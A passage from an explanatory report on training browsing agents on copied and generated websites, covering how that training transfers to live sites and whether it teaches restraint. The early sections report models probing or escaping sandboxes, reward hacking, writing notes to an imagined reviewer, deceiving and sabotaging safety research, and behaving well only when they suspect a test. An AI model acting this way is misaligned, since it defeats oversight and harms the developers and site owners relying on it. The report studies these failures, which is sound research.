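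A developer can go further and build tasks that test restraint. Anthropic's environments with a legitimate obstacle reward an agent only for accepting that it can't finish. If the agent gives up half the time and tries to get around the obstacle the other half, the average reward is 0.5 and getting around it has an advantage of −0.5. This discourages the agent twice as strongly as the sealed copy in the example does. A live site can't teach this lesson because nobody there rewards an agent for stopping.

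Newer models seem to have learned to probe or break out of sandboxes less often, though the improvement hasn't been steady. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks in software, data and system maintenance that they couldn't complete without doing so in a simulated sandbox. Opus 4.8 tried in 35% of runs and the newer Mythos 5 in 59%, but Opus 5 tried in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic has no confirmed explanation, but suspects that reward hacking during training drives the differences and that removing exploitable environments helped.

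The case for no is that all these measures depend on the designer's foresight. A checker can fail an agent for opening a marked account, but not for taking a route nobody thought of, so a new route initially keeps whatever advantage it offers. More capable models find more of these routes. Rogero concludes that making environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but that preventing all of it usually isn't feasible.

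Problems are harder to foresee at scale. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. People had to decide on every environment the software flagged, and some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so weak environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had apparently picked up the habit in environments where the prompt did mention one. The company noticed because the notes were visible, and it might have missed a habit that left no trace in the text.

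Watanabe argues that rules precise enough to write in code, such as a ban on outside connections, belong in the environment, because no reward can lead an agent to use a connection that doesn't exist. He adds that the agent shouldn't be able to reach the answers or the checker, and that stopping a run shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. General attitudes, such as preferring legitimate solutions, belong in the model, where training can only make violations less likely. Software that enforces a ban can also have flaws, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so rules built into the environment can fail too.

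On this evidence, a well-built copy can keep an agent from gaining by most of the overreach its designer anticipates, and evidence from the newest models suggests that this is worth doing. But a copy can't do this for overreach in general. It removes the reward for reaching things that exist only outside, keeps the reward for exploiting things inside that the checker doesn't protect, and has almost no effect on attempts that are rare or don't lower the agent's reward. How much this matters depends on how often the agent tries something the designer didn't foresee, and a developer learns only about the attempts that someone notices.

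### Restraint for copies alone

Even if a designer ensured that no kind of overreach increased the agent's reward on copies, training would teach restraint only there. The policy gradient averages over the situations, s, that occur in training. If all of them are copies, it does not directly train the agent in how to act on a real site.

Watanabe considers two versions of a model that behave identically on every copy they train on, but only one of which behaves well on real sites. Both earn the same reward on every episode, so training can't favour one over the other. He shows that training on the same situations more often doesn't help, because the two versions still behave identically in them. Only new situations in which they would behave differently can tell them apart.

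The argument shows that training could produce the careless version, not that it tends to. Models usually carry habits over to situations that resemble the ones they practised in, and a copy can closely resemble a real site, but the habits carry over only if the agent hasn't learned to treat the difference as important. An agent might learn restraint only for exercises, because exercises have graders, and drop it on a real site that it believed was ungraded. Carelessness learned on copies could also carry over if the agent mistook a real site for a copy, as Mythos 5 did.

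There is some evidence that restraint learned in one setting can fail to carry over to others. In a 2025 Anthropic study, learning to reward hack made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Testing only the chats would therefore have missed the remaining problem.

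Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the 80-environment experiment, habits spread well beyond the tasks where models learned them, and good habits might spread in the same way. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning declined in its newer models before the company began tracking it closely, so a change made for other reasons may have reduced it. But nearly all of these measurements come from simulations, where a model may be careful only because it suspects it is being tested.

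Developers might be able to teach restraint more easily with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. When the model cheats, it is then following instructions, so it doesn't learn to break rules. Rogero writes that this prevented the wider bad behaviour better than training with human feedback did, but that researchers have found gaps and nobody fully understands why it works. The method also relies on the model treating training and real use as different, while a developer who wants restraint on real sites needs the model to ignore that difference.

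If Watanabe is right, more episodes on the same copied sites won't help, but a wider range of copies might. A developer could mix obviously fake sites with convincing ones, give only some of them real addresses, and enforce the same limits on all of them. An agent would then gain nothing by working out which kind it was on.

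## How skills learned on copies carry over to the live web

Transfer is how far skill gained on copies carries over to real websites. A developer who trains an agent in a copied shop usually wants it to work in real shops, so transfer largely determines whether the training was worth its cost. A wider range of copies might teach an agent both skill and restraint that last on real sites.

To measure transfer properly, a developer would train two versions of one model with the same amount of computing, one only on copies and the other only on live sites. Both would then attempt the same tasks on real sites that neither had trained on, live or as a copy.

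If the copies imitate the test sites, the agent may score well because it already knows those sites, as WebRL's agents may have known WebArena's. Without a version trained on live sites for comparison, a gain of ten points could be an excellent result or half of what training on the live web would have achieved. Both versions should get the same amount of computing rather than the same number of attempts, because speed is one of the advantages of copies. That advantage can be modest, since Kar and colleagues found that local sites made Weblica's training only 30 to 40% faster overall.

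Sun and colleagues came close to this design for search engines when they found that simulated results trained a model about as well as Google did. The evidence for websites is less complete. Training with Weblica or VeriEnv improved models' scores on live sites, but neither team trained a comparison model on live sites with the same amount of computing.

### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon, trained agents in it, and then tested them on Amazon and eBay.

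Crowdworkers wrote 12,087 shopping requests, each based on one product. One is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than $90. The checker turns this into four conditions: waterproof, soft sole, the right colour and the right price. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles for $80 meets three of the four and earns 0.75. The reward drops further if the product is the wrong type.

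One agent learned by imitating about 1,000 human shopping sessions, and a second followed the same imitation training with reinforcement learning. For comparison, a simple program searched for the request word for word and bought the first result. The team then tested all three on 100 requests per live site, with no further training, and scored the purchases by hand. The table shows the average score out of 100, with the percentage of perfect purchases in brackets.

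| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 45.6 (9.6) | 45.8 (19) | 31.7 (7) |
| Imitation | 59.9 (29.1) | 61.5 (27) | 58.2 (21) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 (28.7) | 65.9 (25) | 62.3 (21) |
| People | 82.1 (59.6) | 88.2 (65) | 79.7 (40) |

The agents did nearly as well on the real sites as on the copy, WebShop. They made fewer perfect purchases on eBay, as did people, probably because the requests describe Amazon products and eBay had fewer exact matches. On Amazon, the trained agents' lead over the simple rule shrank from about 19 points to between 6 and 8, because Amazon's search engine made the rule twice as successful. The agents had probably learned, in part, to cope with WebShop's weaker search.

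A weakness the agent developed in WebShop also appeared on the live sites. During reinforcement learning, it began buying sooner, and its average episode fell from 9.4 pages to 4.8. It also got worse at choosing options such as size and colour. Its option score was about 6 points lower than the imitation agent's in WebShop, 7 points lower on Amazon and 13 points lower on eBay.

The test was easier than shopping on the real pages because the team's software converted them into simplified text for the agents, which could only search or choose from a list of buttons. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's choice of products can transfer, but not whether the agent could have handled the real page layouts.

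### Fara-1.5's mixture of live and generated sites

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three browsing agents trained at Microsoft on both live and generated sites. The models have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, work from screenshots, and learn by imitating successful attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Attempts on live sites make up 60.0% of the training data and attempts on generated sites 12.8%. Another 12.5% covers filling in forms and dealing with users. The rest is mostly single-step exercises, such as finding a button on a screenshot.

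The team uses live sites for tasks that need no login and have no lasting effects. GPT-5.4 is not allowed to create accounts or post on forums there. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions after another model checks each one. If a question would lead to a real payment, message or registration, the team stops and discards the attempt.

The six generated sites cover email, calendars, scheduling, media streaming, a marketplace and software for managing machine learning experiments. The agent can finish a booking or send a message on these sites. For each site, people record themselves using a real service, and a coding agent writes a working copy with its own database. People then review the copy and send it back for repairs, usually three to five times.

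An attempt enters the training data only if it passes three checks:

1. **Correctness.** On live sites, a group of language models writes a list of criteria and scores the attempt against it, and the attempt needs at least 0.8. On generated sites, software lists every database row that changed, and a language model judges whether those changes, and no others, match the task. For questions, the model compares the answer with a stored one.
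2. **Efficiency.** A language model looks for loops and wasted clicks and rates the attempt from 1 to 5. The attempt needs at least 4.
3. **Asking at the right moment.** The agent must stop and consult the user before it does something irreversible without permission or needs information it doesn't have.

The team found that the database check makes fewer mistakes than the judge used for live sites, so they prefer a generated site whenever a task can run on one.

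The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on live sites, and the Fara results are averages over three runs. WebVoyager covers well-known sites. Fara-7B is the team's previous model, which was trained only on live sites.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion | 80.8 | 57.3 | 27.4 |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | 86.6 | 63.4 | 32.3 |
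| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | 89.3 | 72.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4, the model they imitate | 93.4 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

These are large gains, but they don't show how much the generated sites contributed, because the team also brought in a stronger model to imitate, rewrote its checks and improved how it proposed tasks. The stronger model alone raised the success rate of the attempts on Online-Mind2Web from 67% to 83%. Awadallah and colleagues didn't train a model on the full mixture minus the generated sites, which would have separated the effect of the sites from that of the other changes.

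Their one direct test of transfer is smaller. They built copies of four sites from the WebVoyager benchmark (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on attempts at tasks in the copies. On the live sites, it completed 83.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from other sites. The gain ranged across the four sites from 5.0 percentage points on Allrecipes to 13.5 on Hugging Face.

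This shows that practice on a copy of a site helps with that site, but not that it teaches general skill. The model trained on the copies also had more training data than the comparison model, so some of the gain could come from extra practice of any kind. The full Fara-1.5 model, trained mostly on live data, scored 89.8% on the same sites.

### Echoverse's twelve worlds

In July 2026, Microsoft Research tested training agents on generated sites with almost no live data. Its Echoverse has ten applications with their own databases, including a bank, a health records system and a code host. It also has two collections that are each for practicing a single control, one for date pickers and one for nested filters, in which one choice changes the options for the next.

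The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate GPT-5.4's successful attempts in all twelve worlds. Its average score on tasks there rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. The gains on live sites were much smaller, as the table shows for an ordinary browser and for Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers that websites are less likely to block.

| Live test | Browser | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
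|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| WebVoyager | Ordinary | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 40.5 | 43.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Ordinary | 29.5 | 37.2 |

Microsoft Research's explanation is that the live tests mostly involve reading public pages, while most of its worlds teach an agent to change records behind a login. This is plausible, since the score on the live GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4% when the team added its code host to the training. But that gain may be only two tasks.

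Training on the two narrow collections, date pickers and filters, worked surprisingly well. The date-picker collection has six kinds of picker in ten settings, from scheduling to insurance. Training on it raised the score on those pickers from 60.0% to 82.6%, and on ten unfamiliar designs from 34.0% to 54.0%. Training on filters raised the score on unfamiliar filter panels from 62.8% to 84.1%. This targeted practice also raised the Online-Mind2Web score from 29.5% to 34.3% in an ordinary browser, more than half of the gain from all twelve worlds. Date pickers and filters appear on almost every kind of site, so skill with them is useful in more places than knowledge of one application.

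In another experiment, the researchers compared shallow copies of Allrecipes and Hugging Face, which have short, separate tasks, with deep copies, in which early choices affect later steps. On the live Hugging Face tasks, training on the deep copy raised the score from 48% to 65%, or about six of 37 tasks, while training on the shallow copy left it unchanged. On Allrecipes, the shallow copy lowered the score from 80% to 75% and the deep copy raised it to 85%. WebVoyager seems to have about 40 tasks for that site, so each change is probably two tasks and could easily be chance. These figures support only part of the researchers' claim that shallow worlds backfired.

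The team also used reinforcement learning in five of the worlds, which raised the score on unseen tasks in those worlds from 58% to 69%. The team reports no live-site score for that model, so it isn't clear whether the improvement carried over to live sites.

### MintAct's copied phones and desktops

Gao and colleagues extended Weblica's generated websites to whole phone and desktop interfaces. Coding agents wrote four base operating systems with core apps, and people checked them. A language model chose the skills to teach by studying recordings of phone and computer use. For each skill, a coding agent changed one of the base systems, for example by adding a checkout to a store app, and wrote tasks for it.

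These interfaces are web pages in a browser without a visible window, so the team can run thousands of them on its training machines. The alternative, an emulator, runs the actual software of a phone or computer inside another machine. Each of the team's emulated desktops takes ten processor cores and 40 GB of memory.

Gao and colleagues trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on generated interfaces and another on emulators, then tested both on the same tasks. This comparison is difficult on the live web. AndroidWorld and OSWorld-Verified use emulated phones and desktops, iOSWorld tests iPhone skills, and Online-Mind2Web uses live websites.

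| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified | iOSWorld | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.6 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 26.5 |
| Base model, then generated interfaces | 60.3 | 38.6 | 18.8 | 30.2 |
| Imitation | 63.8 | 42.6 | 12.8 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then generated interfaces | 59.8 | 39.4 | 22.3 | 28.9 |
| Imitation, then emulators | 66.7 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 32.8 |

Practice on generated interfaces improved the base model's scores on every test, including the live websites. But once a model had learned from attempts on the emulators, the same practice lowered its scores by 4.0 points on AndroidWorld and 3.2 points on OSWorld-Verified. The model still improved on iOSWorld, where it had no earlier practice.

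Emulator training had an advantage on AndroidWorld and OSWorld-Verified because the model had practised in the same emulators. Both versions had already imitated attempts on websites, but the emulator stage added no practice on websites or iPhones. The emulator version still scored higher than the version trained on generated interfaces, by 3.9 points on websites and 2.5 on iPhones, so the realistic environment seems to have taught somewhat more general skills. However, the table doesn't adjust for cost, and the generated interfaces are faster to use, so training on them could still produce a better model on a fixed budget.

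Gao and colleagues also trained a specialist only on generated websites, starting from the imitation model. The next table compares gains on copies with gains elsewhere for their experiments and Echoverse.

| Training | Score on copies | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Echoverse, all worlds | 36.5 → 67.1 | Online-Mind2Web: 40.5 → 43.4 |
| Generated websites, after imitation | 57.5 → 77.1 | Online-Mind2Web: 30.0 → 39.8 |
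| Generated phones, from the base model | 26.9 → 45.6 | AndroidWorld: 47.6 → 60.3 |
| Generated desktops, from the base model | 39.3 → 67.9 | OSWorld-Verified: 33.9 → 38.6 |

In every row, the gain elsewhere is smaller than the gain on copies, ranging from about a tenth of it to about two-thirds. These fractions are rough because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, but they show that scores on copies are poor predictors of scores on real sites or software.

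### WebGym's practice on live sites

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the live web. They collected tasks from ten existing sets and had GPT-4o split some of the harder ones into smaller tasks, for a total of 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. They tested the agent on 1,167 other tasks, each on a different website that was not in the training set.

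The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on these unseen sites. GPT-4o scored 27.1% and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks, but both models are now old and used a different clicking method. As in VeriEnv, the model learns only from its successful attempts.

The team can't read a live site's database, so GPT-4o also writes a list of facts to check for each task. For the task of finding an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a Chopin Competition prize winner, the list has nine facts, including the pianist's prize, a video link and the concert's venue. After each attempt, GPT-4o picks out the screenshots that contain evidence and checks each fact against them and the agent's answer. The attempt earns 1 if every fact passes and 0 otherwise. For the few tasks with a stored answer, that answer overrides GPT-4o's judgment.

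Bai and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 80 attempts. The list of facts made GPT-4o stricter, so it passed fewer failed attempts but also rejected more successful ones. The researchers accept this because, in their method, wrongly rejecting a success only wastes an attempt, while wrongly accepting a failure teaches the agent a mistake. The test scores apparently come from the same kind of judge, so some of the gain could come from the agent getting better at satisfying it.

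The team keeps a list of sites that refuse access and avoids them in later training. This saves time, but a model trained on the live web also gets no practice on the sites that try hardest to keep robots out.

Slow sites also delayed training. In simple systems, a group of browsers moves in step, so each step waits for the slowest page. With 64 processor cores, Bai and colleagues needed 264 minutes to collect 1,800 attempts this way, but only 48.6 minutes when each browser ran at its own speed. With 128 cores, it took about 30 minutes on 24 Nvidia H100 chips.

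Slow pages may also have affected what the agent learned. The team drops any step that leaves the screenshot unchanged, because the untrained model often repeated a useless click. If a page is slow to respond, a correct click could be dropped too.

WebGym and Weblica started from the same Qwen model, but their gains aren't directly comparable. Weblica's version with generated sites gained 10.6 points on Online-Mind2Web, and WebGym's gained 16.7 on its own test. The tests and judges differ, and Weblica's model also imitated a larger model first. Bai and colleagues couldn't simply use Weblica's tests either, because WebGym's training tasks draw on both Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop. Finding out which method improves the model more would require running both on new sites with the same amount of computing.

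### Whether variety matters more than volume

Awadallah and colleagues claim that diversity of environments matters more than volume of data. They cite other work for this and did not test it themselves, but two other teams have measured it.

Microsoft Research increased the number of training attempts from 6,400 to 20,000 while keeping the same worlds. The score in those worlds kept rising slowly, but the WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. In a separate experiment, the team increased the number of domains from two to twelve, and both the average score in the worlds and the WebVoyager score kept rising. The team doesn't claim a steady rise on Online-Mind2Web. It also doesn't say whether it kept the number of attempts fixed, so some of the gains could come from extra data.

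WebGym gives cleaner evidence on how topic variety affects performance on unseen sites. Bai and colleagues removed half of the topic areas from their training set, which left 53% of the tasks, and trained for about the same number of attempts. The agent's best score on unseen sites was 31.0%, compared with 34.5% when it trained on every topic area. The smaller set still had about 150,000 tasks for some 36,000 attempts, so the agent wasn't just repeating the same tasks. An agent trained only on easy tasks reached 36.9%, probably because the easy tasks cover far more sites than the hard ones.

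This supports a narrower claim than Awadallah and colleagues make. Beyond a certain point, more attempts on the same few sites do little to improve performance on real sites, but new kinds of sites still help. Before that point, more attempts help a lot. In *CUA-GYM*, doubling the examples helped much more than moving from 10 environments to 80.

The teams are also connected. Taymanov and Whitehead worked on both *WebGym* and *Fara-1.5*, and Microsoft Research thanks them in its account of Echoverse. Agreement among the teams is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

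### What copies leave out

Awadallah and colleagues list layout, adverts, delays and changing content among the differences between their copies and the real sites. Other differences include bot checks, rare sites and the presence of other people. Researchers have measured how much some of these differences reduce performance on live sites, but can only guess at the effect of others.

| Missing from most copies | Evidence of a cost |
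|---|---|
| Bot checks | Measured on live sites by Microsoft Research |
| Rare sites and unfamiliar designs | Measured on live sites by Bai and colleagues |
| Slow or failing pages | Measured on copies by Kara et al. |
| Adverts and pop-ups | Presumed |
| Changing content | Mostly presumed |
| Other users | Presumed |

Bot checks have the most clearly measured effect. In the Echoverse tests, switching from Browserbase to an ordinary browser lowered scores by 6 to 16 points. The model trained on copies lost about as much as the untrained one on WebVoyager, and less on Online-Mind2Web. These figures show how much blocking hurts an agent in use, but not that training with bot checks would recover the lost points. Such training could also teach an agent to get around the checks, so a developer may do better to seek permission from the sites.

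Leaving rare sites out of training hurts performance because an agent can't learn a design it never sees. WebGym's score fell by 3.5 points without half of its topic areas. Date pickers show the same problem on a smaller scale. Even after training, the model failed 46% of tasks with unfamiliar designs, compared with about 17% for designs it had practised on, though the unfamiliar designs were also harder before training.

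Developers can add adverts to a copy, as well as slow or failing pages like those Kara et al. added. *ShopGym* (2026), a system for generating test shops, includes a home page with a promotional pop-up that the agent must deal with. Nobody seems to have trained agents with and without adverts and compared them on live sites, so the effect of adverts in training on live performance is unknown.

Live tests go out of date as web content changes, but that doesn't show that training on fixed content harms an agent. WebShop's agents kept most of their scores on Amazon and eBay, where the products and search engines were new to them. However, those agents chose from simplified text, and an agent that works from screenshots might have more trouble with a redesigned page than with a new list of products.

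The absence of other users is the hardest gap to assess. In most copies, nobody else acts while the agent works, though a generated shop can hold thousands of customer accounts, and in Echoverse a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars. On a real site, another shopper may buy the last kettle while the agent is typing the address. An agent that has never seen this happen might assume the order went through, or it might notice the error and look for another kettle.
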